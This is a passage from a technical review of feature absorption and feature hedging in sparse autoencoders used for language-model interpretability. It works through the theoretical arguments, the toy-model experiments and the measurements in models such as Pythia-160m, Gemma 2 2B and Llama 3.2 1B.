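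Fixed strengths matter more, because a child latent can replace the parent latent completely and without error only if the two concepts' strengths keep a fixed ratio. If the parent occurs at strength a and the child at strength b, the parent latent fires at a − δb, and the reconstruction is exact only while δb is at most a. With δ = 1 and b = 1, a parent at 1.2 leaves its latent firing weakly at 0.2, which is partial absorption. A parent at 0.75 is reconstructed at 1, because the child's decoder adds a full unit of it, and the squared error is 0.0625.

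The proof also needs the child never to occur alone. If it does, with probability p₀₁, its latent adds a parent component that isn't there, and the squared error is δ². Within this family, the loss is then lowest at

δ = λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁)

or at 1 if this exceeds 1. For a child that occurs without its parent 5% of the time, the formula gives δ = 9.5λ, so full absorption pays only when λ is at least about 0.105. The formula is a poor guide to trained SAEs, however. At the penalty Chanin and colleagues give for their toy SAEs, 0.00003, it implies almost no absorption, yet in the toy SAE they trained on such data the parent latent fired about a third more weakly when the child was present.

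That mismatch illustrates the proof's main limit. The proof compares only weights within one family, so it does not rule out a better dictionary outside that family or show where training ends up. Chanin and colleagues state this condition when they conclude that gradient descent will favour absorption "assuming the SAE learns or is constrained to these forms".

### Longer chains and siblings

The same construction works for a chain such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Each latent's encoder is its own feature's direction minus the direction of the next, more specific feature. Only the latent for the most specific feature present then fires, and its decoder can be the sum of that feature's direction and the directions of all the features above it in the chain.

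| Features present | L1 cost, separate latents | L1 cost, full absorption | Same, with unit-length decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

On an input that reaches depth m, absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by m − 1, or by m − √m with unit-length decoders. The average reduction grows more slowly with depth because deep features are rare. For a chain of three features with rates of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01, the average penalty is 0.31 with separate latents and 0.25 with full absorption. The third level accounts for only 0.01 of that 0.06 reduction.

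Siblings complicate this if they can occur together. Suppose the latents for "corgi" and "greyhound" have both fully absorbed "dog". The reconstruction of a text that mentions both breeds then includes the "dog" direction twice, and no latent can subtract the extra copy because activations cannot be negative. Unless "dog" is twice as strong in such a text, the reconstruction is exact only up to δ = 1/2. Exclusive siblings do not cause this conflict, so a parent can be absorbed completely into any number of them.

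### The best dictionary for two features

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) describes the best dictionary overall for two nested features, without the restriction to a single family, and attributes the result to MAIS, a 2026 research agenda by the mathematician Lionel Levine. One decoder direction lies on the parent and the other on the normalised joint direction, (f₁ + f₂)/√2 in the notation above. This is the δ = 1 dictionary with unit-length decoders. Plascencia calls the result a merge, although the parent keeps its own latent.

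Levine's result concerns exact coding, in which an optimiser finds the best activations for each input without an encoder. For features of fixed strength, a short argument gives the same optimum. A weighted sum of unit-length directions can't be longer than the sum of its coefficients. The activations that reconstruct an input x therefore have an L1 norm of at least ‖x‖, and they reach this minimum only when every active latent points along x. A nested pair produces only two different non-zero inputs, f₁ and f₁ + f₂, so a dictionary of two latents can reach the minimum on both by giving each input its own direction. No other dictionary of two latents does this.

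Allowing some reconstruction error in return for smaller activations does not change the best directions, as long as λ is small enough that the latents still fire. An ordinary ReLU encoder with biases can also produce the required activations, so in this small case full absorption is the global minimum of the SAE's own loss.

The argument also shows why absorption needs no extra latents when features are nested. Two independent features produce three non-zero combinations (either one alone, or both), so two latents are too few to give each combination its own. In a tree with exclusive siblings at every level, each possible input is a path from the root to some feature, so there are exactly as many combinations as features. A dictionary with one latent per feature can therefore give every combination its own latent.

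*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) credits Till (2024) with the argument that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than individual features. The paper describes absorption as feature splitting with a leftover category, so that the "starts with S" latent comes to represent only S-words without their own latent. In its analysis, a candidate optimum with hierarchical features is unstable unless their directions align perfectly. Absorption turns the hierarchy into mutually exclusive features, which are stable.

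Neither result shows that an SAE with many features will reach such an optimum. Plascencia warns that the exact-coding optimum may differ from what a trained encoder finds, and saw no merges when running an experiment Levine had proposed.

Peng and colleagues prove a theorem that points the other way, using a different objective. For hierarchical features, they show that a sufficiently large dictionary with appropriately chosen sparsity recovers parent and child together. They set a maximum number of active latents, equal to the most features any input contains, and minimise reconstruction error alone. Absorption still frees a latent on child inputs, but using fewer latents than the maximum does not lower the loss. In the two-feature example, every δ would give the same loss if the parent's strength were constant. If it varied, absorption would raise the loss, because the child's latent would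 sometimes add too much of the parent. If the maximum is lower than the inputs need, freeing a latent becomes useful again.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, under a richness condition, no dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents per input than the true one. The condition requires that every combination of features, up to the maximum number, occurs in some input. Nested features fail this condition too, so the theorem does not rule out the absorbed dictionary, which describes the activations exactly with fewer active latents.

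### Absorption as a place where training gets stuck

In a competing account, optimisation causes absorption. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study spurious minima, points where training can stall although better solutions exist. Their results concern partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss as long as the same features activate the same latents.

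The simplest example from Tang and colleagues has two orthogonal features and two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. The first latent fires for both features and outputs half of each, while the second never fires. Each feature contributes an error of 1/2, for a total loss of 1. The gradient is zero, even though giving each latent one feature would bring the loss to zero. Tang and colleagues prove that a minimum like this exists for every pattern that divides the features among the latents and assigns at least two to one of them, provided an encoder can produce the pattern.

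Tang and colleagues then apply this to hierarchical concepts. They prove that if an encoder can have one latent respond to all dog breeds, some encoder can also split off one breed. For example, one latent might fire only for border collies and another for golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. This resembles absorption, and they conclude that hierarchical concepts naturally lead to partial minima with absorption.

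Their setting is quite different from that of the δ proof. The loss they analyse contains only reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. Their parent is present whenever one of its subconcepts is, and is not represented separately in the activation patterns. They also approximate the loss by scoring each feature on inputs where it appears alone. For n features, each absent with probability at least S, they bound the error of this approximation by n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest reconstruction error.

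That bound holds for independent features but can fail for nested ones. If a parent and child each occur on 1% of inputs, always together, the approximation leaves out all of those inputs because neither feature is ever alone. Its error can then be as large as 0.01C, while the stated bound is 0.0004C. The bound still assumes independence in the probability it uses for two features coinciding.

Better optimisation should reduce absorption if SAEs absorb features because training gets stuck, but increase it if the loss rewards absorption. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that reinitialising dead latents (those that never fire) led to a lower final loss. This supports the idea that SAEs get stuck, but the lower loss could come with either more absorption or less. For nested features under an L1 penalty, the δ proof and the two-feature optimum explain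 absorption more directly.

### When a penalty removes the children

The theorem in *HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, concerns parent-only coding, which is the reverse of what happens to "short".

Their generator starts with a parent direction v and a separate direction rᵢ for each child, all of length 1 and at right angles. Child i has the direction v + αrᵢ, where α sets how far it differs from its parent. Each child occurs independently with probability p. If k children are present, their sum is

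x = kv + α Σ rᵢ

The parent never occurs alone, and its strength equals the number of children present. Zhang and colleagues compare two dictionaries under a loss of squared error plus λ for each active latent:

- Child coding has a latent for each v + αrᵢ. It uses k latents and makes no error, so its loss is λk.
- Parent-only coding has a single latent for v. The best activation is k, which leaves all the rᵢ parts unexplained, so its loss is α²k + λ.

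Parent-only coding is at least as cheap when λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k, or

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active children, k, grows. At k = 1 there is no finite threshold, because parent-only coding has a loss of α² + λ, which is higher than the loss of λ from using the child's own latent at every penalty. Exclusive siblings always have k = 1, so under the theorem, dropping the children is never better for them.

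The child-coding dictionary already looks like the result of absorption in the usual sense, since every child's decoder contains v and there is no separate parent latent. The dictionary an interpreter would prefer, with one latent for v and one for each rᵢ, also reconstructs x exactly, but its loss is λ(k + 1). This is higher than the loss of child coding at every positive penalty, including when k = 1. For this generator, the sparsity penalty therefore always favors absorption over the interpreter's dictionary, but parent-only coding replaces absorption when the penalty is high and several siblings occur together.

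Zhang and colleagues also consider dictionaries with the parent and some of the rᵢ, and show that for a fixed k at least one of the two pure strategies always does at least as well. When they also assume that a Matryoshka SAE fixes its first latent to v, they get a lower threshold of α², because adding a latent for an rᵢ then reduces the loss only if λ is below α².

Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on synthetic data for 30 combinations of family size and α², with p = 0.3 and 20,000 samples for each. They calculated both costs on every sample with at least two active children, and found the penalty at which parent-only coding had the lower cost on at least half of them. The formula, evaluated at the most common k, was never off by more than 5.3%. This mostly confirms the algebra, since the check compares the same two costs as the theorem and leaves out k = 1. They also trained TopK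 SAEs on 16 combinations. In 12, the switch came within one step of the predicted limit on active latents. In the other four, all with families of 16, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for individual children.

### The test in Pythia-160m

Zhang and colleagues used public TopK SAEs for the language model Pythia-160m. They took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and estimated α² for each family from the model's activations. They could not observe how many children were active, so they substituted the family's size for k in the formula.

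They preregistered the measure and pass mark for the first test. For each family of words, they identified the latent that was most often the most active, then measured the share of the family's words for which it was the most active. A higher threshold should lower this share, so they required a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower across 50 families. The result was +0.41. A replication at another place in the network, using Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, gave +0.12 and +0.49.

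Zhang and colleagues traced much of the positive correlation to family size. In a family of four, one latent has a larger share by chance than in a family of ten, and the formula also gives smaller families higher thresholds. After they subtracted the chance share, the correlations fell to nearly zero, so they no longer count against the theorem, but they don't support it either.

They then replaced the measure with how well the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction, minus how well they match the individual children on average. They developed this measure on the original families, choosing the family mean as the shared direction at layer 6 and the first principal component at layer 11. They kept these choices fixed when they tested new families, controlling for family size.

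| Layer | Correlation, original families | Correlation, new families | Number of new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 |

The correlations have the predicted sign, and none of 500 random regroupings of the children produced correlations as strong. This is reasonable evidence that the decoder directions reflect real word families, but much weaker evidence for the threshold. When family size is held constant, the threshold varies only with α², so the correlations show that tightly clustered families have a better-matched shared direction. That could be true without any switch between two ways of coding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not jointly matched the random groups for word frequency, lexical similarity, decoder length and depth in the hierarchy.

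Another problem is that the researchers measured one word at a time, and a token for "apple" is not also a token for "pear", so k = 1. The theorem has no finite threshold in this case. To vary k, they added stored activations for one to four children and passed the sums through the SAE. The response along the parent direction rose with the number of children, but adding vectors that share a component would tend to produce this anyway.

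Finally, they added the recovered directions to the model's activations at layer 6. The parent direction raised the model's preference for the parent category by a median of 0.0523 logits (the model's raw output scores), and random directions had almost no effect. The child directions raised it by the same amount, so the intervention could not distinguish the parent direction from the child directions.

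## Toy experiments with a latent for every feature

An absorbing dictionary can have a lower loss than one with a separate latent for each feature, but this doesn't tell us which one an SAE will learn in training. Chanin and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on artificial activations whose features they had chosen. A companion blog post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, reports further runs.

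### Four features, four latents

The basic experiment has four features with orthogonal directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. One feature is present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. Every input is the sum of the directions of the features present. The SAE has four latents and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.00003, and it trains on 100 million inputs.

When the four features occur independently, the SAE recovers all of them, and each latent's encoder and decoder both match one feature. Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rare features a child of the frequent one, so that it occurs only when its parent does, while keeping its rate at 5%. The post gives these activations:

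| Features present | Parent latent | Child latent | Latent for an unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Unrelated feature only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

This is full absorption because the child latent's decoder combines the parent and child directions. Its activation of 1.42 is close to the √2 expected with a unit-length decoder. The parent latent's decoder still matches the parent feature perfectly, so decoder directions alone would not reveal that this latent fails to fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent feature.

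The comparison isolates dependence well because the two versions differ only in which features occur together. Directions, strengths, individual rates and the average number of features per input (0.40) are the same in both. The two unrelated features in the nested run serve as controls. They are as rare as the child, and the SAE recovers both, so rarity can't explain what happens to the child.

Absorption can develop even when an SAE starts at the correct dictionary, so an unlucky starting point can't explain it either. In a toy test of Matryoshka SAEs, *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues, used a parent present on 25% of inputs with three children, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The baseline was an ordinary SAE that started at the correct dictionary. Training moved it away, and the parent latent's encoder acquired negative components along all three children. If absorption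 happened only because training got stuck, as in the account by Tang and colleagues, this SAE should have stayed where it began.

### When the parent's strength varies

Features in a real network probably vary in strength. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the parent's strength vary around 1 and kept the child's fixed. (The post gives the spread as a standard deviation of 0.1, the paper as a variance of 0.1.)

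| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

This is partial absorption, which becomes full once the parent feature is weak enough. The post's run gave nearly the same values for the parent latent (0.20, 0.10 and 0).

The child latent supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction on every child input, which explains the whole table. The parent latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the child latent supplies slightly too much, so the parent latent does not activate. The child latent's activation also matches this value, since √(1 + 0.78²) is 1.27. In the δ proof's terms, training stopped at δ ≈ 0.78.

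Chanin and colleagues describe the weak firing as a correction for the fixed ratio in which the child latent adds parent and child. The correction adds little to the penalty. With both features at strength 1, the activations sum to 1.49, compared with 1.41 for full absorption and 2 for separate latents. A larger δ would lower the penalty further, but more inputs would have a parent too weak for the fixed ratio. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, only about 1.4% of parent strengths fall below 0.78.

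The parent latent fires at 0.22 for a feature that is fully present, so anyone who reads activations as strengths would be badly misled. A test that checks only whether the parent latent fails to fire would miss this problem. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, extended the original absorption measure to include such cases.

### When the child sometimes occurs alone

Few concepts in text are likely to nest without exception, so in the next variation the parent is present in only 95% of the child's occurrences. All strengths are again 1.

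| Run | Parent latent, parent only | Parent latent, both present | Child latent, both present | Child latent, child only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Post, λ = 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Post, λ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

Absorption therefore doesn't require perfect nesting. With the weaker penalty in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the child latent absorbs about 39% of the parent direction. With a penalty four times as strong, it absorbs the whole parent direction, and the parent latent again doesn't fire on child inputs. The SAE then reconstructs the child feature badly when it appears without the parent, because the child latent's decoder adds equal amounts of both. The best activation for that latent is 0.71, which leaves a squared error of 0.5.

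The post could not explain why, in the run with the stronger penalty, the child latent's encoder also contained some of the parent direction. A possible reason is that the latent fires at 1.40 with the parent and at only 0.70 without it, so it has to respond to the parent. A negative bias can keep it silent when the parent occurs alone.

These penalties are far larger than the 0.00003 of the basic experiment. The larger penalties bring the trained SAEs closer to the formula for imperfect nesting in the δ family, but a gap remains. The formula gives δ values of about 0.05 and 0.19 for the two runs, whereas training reached about 0.39 and 1.

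Much weaker dependence between features does no harm in these toy experiments. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with two latents on two features, the second of which occurs with probability 0.2 when the first is present and 0.1 when it is absent. The SAE recovered both features, and did so again when they swapped the two probabilities to make the features anticorrelated. In the positively correlated version, 60% of the second feature's occurrences come without the first, so a latent for the second feature that absorbed the first would often reconstruct the first when it was absent. Absorption presumably stops lowering the loss somewhere between 5% and 60% exceptions, at a point that depends on the penalty and that these runs don't determine.

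### A cap instead of a penalty

To check that absorption isn't specific to the L1 penalty, Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with K = 2 on 12 orthogonal features. The parent is present on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those, while the other ten features occur independently at 15% each. The encoder and decoder again showed a clear absorption pattern.

The average input contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the cap of two latents. Full absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is below the cap.

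A cap that is too tight also damages the dictionary when no features are nested. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, with one correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents recovered all five features when the cap was 2, the true average number of active features per input. At 1.8, even an SAE that started from the correct dictionary drifted away from it, and the other four latents each took on part of the correlated feature. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative part of it, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features. In a larger version with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, they set the cap at 5. The trained dictionary, with its mixed latents, had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary.

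So the 12-feature run is good evidence for absorption when the cap is slightly too low, but not under every cap. A high enough cap would remove the incentive to absorb, as in the theorem by Peng and colleagues. This may not help much in practice, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In a tied SAE, each latent uses the same direction for its encoder and its decoder. When *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* repeated the nested four-feature experiment with tied weights, absorption disappeared and the SAE recovered all four features.

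Absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. An absorbed parent latent fires only when the parent occurs without the child, but its decoder adds the plain parent direction. If its encoder must also be the parent direction, its response is 1 whether or not the child is present, so it can't switch off when the child appears. A child latent that also carried the parent direction would then add a second copy of that direction. Giving the parent latent a negative child component would switch it off on child inputs, but would also add that component to the reconstruction whenever the parent occurred alone. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, makes the general point that a tied SAE can reduce interference between its latents only by making their directions orthogonal.

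However, orthogonal directions can still be the wrong ones. For example, one latent could lie along the sum of the parent and child directions and another along their difference, both scaled to length 1. These latents are orthogonal, and a tied SAE without biases can use them to reconstruct the parent exactly, with or without the child. Their activations sum to 1.41 on every input that contains the parent. For the correct dictionary, the average sum is 1 + q, where q is the share of the parent's inputs that also contain the child. In the toy, q = 0.2, so the correct dictionary averages 1.2 and has the lower sparsity penalty. Above about q = 0.41, the wrong dictionary has the lower penalty, although training could still settle on the correct one because it remains a local minimum. Tying may therefore work in the toy partly because the parent usually occurs without the child.

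Tied weights also fail to prevent absorption when the cap on active latents is tight. Suppose a tied SAE has two latents, only one of which may fire. One points along the parent feature and the other along the sum of parent and child. On a child input, the second latent has the larger response, so the cap keeps the parent latent from firing. The result is full absorption with exact reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that if two orthogonal features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error for such an SAE mixes them.

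The experiments so far don't involve superposition, because the space always has more dimensions than there are features. The first post also tests 10 features in 9 dimensions, with cosines of about ±0.1 between them. An untied SAE still absorbed the parent. A tied SAE still recovered every direction, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero. A negative bias can remove the interference between tied latents, but also weakens their correct activations. An untied encoder can instead tilt a latent's encoder direction away from a similar feature. Bricken and colleagues untied their SAEs partly because this helps separate similar features.

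Tying also costs sparsity. In the four-feature toy, the correct dictionary uses 0.40 latents per input and the absorbing one 0.35.

### Spare latents

Having more latents than features creates a different problem, even when the features are independent. *Broken Latents* trained SAEs with eight latents on four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. In the untied SAE, two latents were dead, two represented the same feature, and one represented two features occurring together. This last case resembles absorption, because the separate latents for the two features don't fire when the combined latent does. An earlier post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, examined whether an L1 penalty leads SAEs to represent common combinations of features instead of the underlying features.

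So feature independence protected the untied SAE only when it had no extra latents. The tied SAE kept one latent for each feature, and its other four latents died, even after two of the features became children of a third.

This didn't carry over to language models. When the researchers trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, they still found patterns that looked like absorption. They suggest this happens because such SAEs have fewer latents than the model has features. Tying also fails in toy models under that condition.

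### Looking for signs of absorption

Absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to detect absorption, but caution that the asymmetry may have other causes. In the toy model with full absorption, the cosine between the two directions is 0.71 for both the parent and the child latent. If a parent's encoder fully subtracts the orthogonal directions of m absorbed children, the cosine is 1/√(1 + m), which falls to 0.5 for three children.

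Real SAEs are asymmetric almost everywhere. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine between latents' encoder and decoder directions in public SAEs. The average for Gemma 2 9B was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones, and the average for Llama 3.1 8B was substantially lower. Absorption could explain some of the asymmetry, but so could ordinary overlap between features. To separate two features whose directions have a cosine of 0.5, each encoder must tilt away from the other feature, which by itself lowers the encoder-decoder cosine to 0.87. A low cosine is therefore a reason to check whether a latent misses some of its inputs, but only weak evidence that it does.

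*Broken Latents* looks for signs of mixed features in the activations instead. In a tied SAE with too few latents, a latent that matched one feature had one peak in its activation histogram, while a latent that mixed features had four. One such mixed latent tracked a child feature but also contained some of the parent and a negative component of a sibling. It fired strongly when the child was present and weakly when only the parent was, and in both cases the sibling's presence shifted the activation.

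The post turned this into a training method. Whenever a latent's activation on an input fell below 70% of its recent maximum, an extra loss term pushed the latent's direction away from that input. This restored clean latents in the toy experiments, although in one of them the SAE then dropped the parent feature. The researchers have struggled to make the method work on language models, perhaps because the peaks overlap in those models.

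In an untied SAE, the histogram would reveal partial absorption but could fail to reveal full absorption. With the parent's strength fixed at 1, partial absorption under imperfect nesting gives the parent latent two peaks, at 1.00 and 0.67. Under full absorption in the basic experiment, the parent latent fires only near 1 and the child latent only near 1.42, so each has a single peak, as a correct latent would.

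## Experiments with too few latents

A latent can absorb a parent feature only if the dictionary has room for both the parent and the child. An SAE trained on a language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features. A feature without a latent can still distort the latents of correlated features, which is called feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues studied this effect first in an SAE with a single latent, then in two language models.

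### One latent for two features

The inputs contain two features, f₁ and f₂, with orthogonal directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present, and f₁ is present in 25% of inputs. Ideally, the latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂. The four experiments differ in how often f₂ occurs with and without f₁.

| Pair | Rate of f₂ when f₁ is present | Rate of f₂ when f₁ is absent | f₂ in the trained latent | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
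|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None | Nothing to remove |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | Positive, about a quarter as large as f₁ | None |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive | Removes the mixing |
| Anticorrelated | 10% | 20% | Negative | None |

The nested pair has the same rates as the parent and child in the four-feature toy, where the SAE had a latent for each and absorbed the parent. With only one latent, the SAE instead adds some of the child to the parent's latent, about equally in the encoder and decoder.

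For the positively correlated pair, the SAE mixed the features at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. A latent that contains some of f₂ can also fire on the 7.5% of inputs where f₂ occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. A nested child never occurs alone, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. A negative component doesn't make it fire on more inputs either, so a stronger penalty can't remove the mixing for the anticorrelated pair. The mixing comes from the missing latent, since the SAEs with two latents recovered both features at the same rates.

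### Why mixing lowers the error

Suppose the latent has activation 1 whenever the parent is present. If its decoder direction is f₁, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child, which leaves a squared error of 1 on the 5% of inputs that contain the child, or 0.050 on average. If the decoder direction is f₁ + 0.2f₂, the error rises from 0 to 0.04 on the 20% of inputs that contain only the parent, but falls from 1 to 0.64 on those that contain both. The average is 0.008 + 0.032 = 0.040.

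The same reasoning gives the sign of the mixing for any pair. The following approximation is not from the paper. It assumes that the latent fires at 1 when f₁ is present and not otherwise. The decoder direction and decoder bias that minimise squared error are then

decoder = f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)] f₂

bias = P(f₂ | not f₁) f₂

The coefficient of f₂ in the decoder is +0.2 for the nested pair, 0 for the independent pair, +0.1 for the positively correlated pair and −0.1 for the anticorrelated pair. These signs match the experiments. The formula for the bias also matches the independent case, where Chanin and colleagues found that the decoder bias had learned f₂ with magnitude 0.2. They suggest thinking of the bias as an always-on latent, which makes it a parent of every feature.

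When the features are independent, the decoder bias keeps f₂ out of the latent. Without it, the single latent with the lowest error would contain 0.62 times as much f₂ as f₁. The bias accounts for the average amount of f₂, so the latent has to account only for how f₂ varies with f₁.

The approximation predicts the size of the mixing less reliably. It gives 0.2 for the nested pair, where the trained SAE had about 0.25. It also predicts half as much mixing for the positively correlated pair as for the nested pair, whereas Chanin and colleagues describe the difference as slight in the blog post that preceded the paper. Its main omission is that the encoder also mixes the features. The latent then fires more strongly when f₂ is present, which favors putting more f₂ in the decoder. If the encoder is free to vary and the penalty is negligible, the best single latent lies along the first principal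 component of the inputs. The ratio of f₂ to f₁ is then 0.25 for the nested pair and 0.23 for the positively correlated pair, which fits the reported results much better. Neither calculation includes the L1 penalty, so neither explains why a strong penalty removed the mixing completely.

The blog post also derives an exact result for a nested pair and a tied latent without biases. Let the parent occur alone with probability pₐ and with its child with probability p_b, and let the latent point along αf₁ + (1 − α)f₂. The squared error is lowest when

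pₐα² + (2p_b − pₐ)α − p_b = 0

For the nested pair above, pₐ = 0.20 and p_b = 0.05, so α is 0.81 and the ratio of child to parent is 0.24. The parent latent is clean (α = 1) only if the child never occurs, so even a rare child still contaminates it slightly.

### Changing the reconstruction loss

Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to the reconstruction term because the mixing remains without a sparsity penalty. They plotted the loss of a tied latent for a parent feature f₁ that occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child f₂ on another 10%. The loss was lowest between f₁ and f₁ + f₂, and raising the L1 coefficient from 0 to 0.1 did not move the minimum. The result was the same when they swapped the two probabilities.

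The blog post tests this more directly by replacing the squared error in the reconstruction term with the length of the error vector, which penalises large errors less heavily. When a parent appears alone on 35% of inputs and with its child on 20%, this loss is lowest exactly at the parent. It also has a local minimum at the equal mixture, where training could get stuck. The researchers therefore started with squared error, which has only one minimum, and switched to the unsquared version partway through training, a method they call snap loss. It removed the mixing for the nested, positively correlated and anticorrelated pairs, and returned the decoder bias to zero.

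Snap loss fails in harder cases. In a toy model with 20 features and five latents, it gave much cleaner latents when the features without latents each occurred on about 10% of inputs, but not when the researchers raised this to 15%. It also failed for a parent feature that had 14 children and never occurred without at least one of them. This seriously limits its use for nested concepts, because a text about a dog usually gives some further detail about the dog.

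In SAEs trained on language models, snap loss did not clearly change reconstruction or SAEBench scores. Chanin and colleagues suggest that hedging in these SAEs is either too strong for snap loss to fix or too weak to notice. The toy results are good evidence that squared error causes hedging, but this test can't measure how much hedging occurs in real SAEs.

### Hedging degree in language models

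Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues looked at what happens when a dictionary grows. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent, then giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the old one, changing the old latent's decoder direction along the direction of the new latent. Under absorption, by contrast, a parent latent's encoder should change when its child gets a latent, but its decoder should stay the same.

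Their measure, the hedging degree, works as follows:

1. Train an SAE, then make a copy with 64 additional latents.
2. Train both versions on the same further text.
3. For each of the original latents, take the difference δ between its decoder directions in the two versions.
4. Measure how much of δ lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and subtract how much lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions.
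5. Average the result over the original latents.

In symbols, with L original latents,

h = (1/L) Σ (‖projection of δᵢ onto new latents‖ − ‖projection of δᵢ onto random directions‖)

A positive h means the old latents moved towards or away from the new ones more than expected by chance. Also training the original SAE for longer ensures that the difference comes from the added latents and not from the extra text.

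The researchers applied this to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, using 250 million tokens before the expansion and 250 million after. They varied SAE width from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero in every SAE. The number of active latents (L0) mattered much less, although BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 hedged somewhat more. BatchTopK SAEs also hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages positive mixing, as it does in the toy model.

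The hedging degree falls with width partly because of how it is calculated. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of 128 latents by half, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. If each new feature is related to a limited number of old latents, averaging over all the old latents will give a lower value in a wider SAE, even if the affected latents change just as much. The value also rises as the researchers add more latents, up to about 250. The hedging degree is therefore better evidence that hedging occurs than of how quickly it declines with width.

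An earlier experiment in the blog post instead measured the proportion of the change in old latents that lay in the space spanned by new ones. The researchers started with a 64-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B and added 64 latents at a time until there were 512. The proportion was about 40–50% at each step, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions. It also fell as the SAE grew, but all these SAEs are tiny by current standards.

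### Adding one latent

To see what such a change looks like, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. After another 250 million tokens, the new latent fired on references to CSS files in the code of web pages. (CSS files specify a page's colours, fonts and layout.)

They then looked for the old latent that had lost the most of the new latent's direction, and found one that fires on "rel", an attribute in web code that states how a linked file relates to the page. Web pages use it most often to link CSS files, but also for other kinds of files, such as icons. The old latent thus looks like the parent of the new one, and it lost part of the child's direction once the child had its own latent.

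Hedging predicts this result, though this is only one example. The researchers also inferred the hierarchy from the text that activates each latent most strongly, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate of co-occurrence.

### Absorption and hedging compared

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction loss |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
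| Which features have latents | Both parent and child | Only one of the two features |
| Dependence required | Nesting, at least approximately | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | Different in each | Roughly the same in both |
| Child's part in the parent's encoder | Negative | Positive |

The two problems have the most clearly separate causes in L1 SAEs. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so in them both problems arise from minimising reconstruction error under a cap on active latents.

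Shrinking the dictionary replaces absorption with hedging. If the dictionary has no latent for "short", no such latent can absorb the "starts with S" direction. But the "starts with S" latent is then likely to pick up part of the "short" direction, along with parts of every other S-word that lacks a latent. Hedging also occurs in the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE because they act as small dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues try to reduce it by reweighting the loss at each level.

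Enlarging the dictionary is not a solution either, unless it has a latent for every feature. A large SAE can have both absorption among the features that have latents and hedging towards those that don't.

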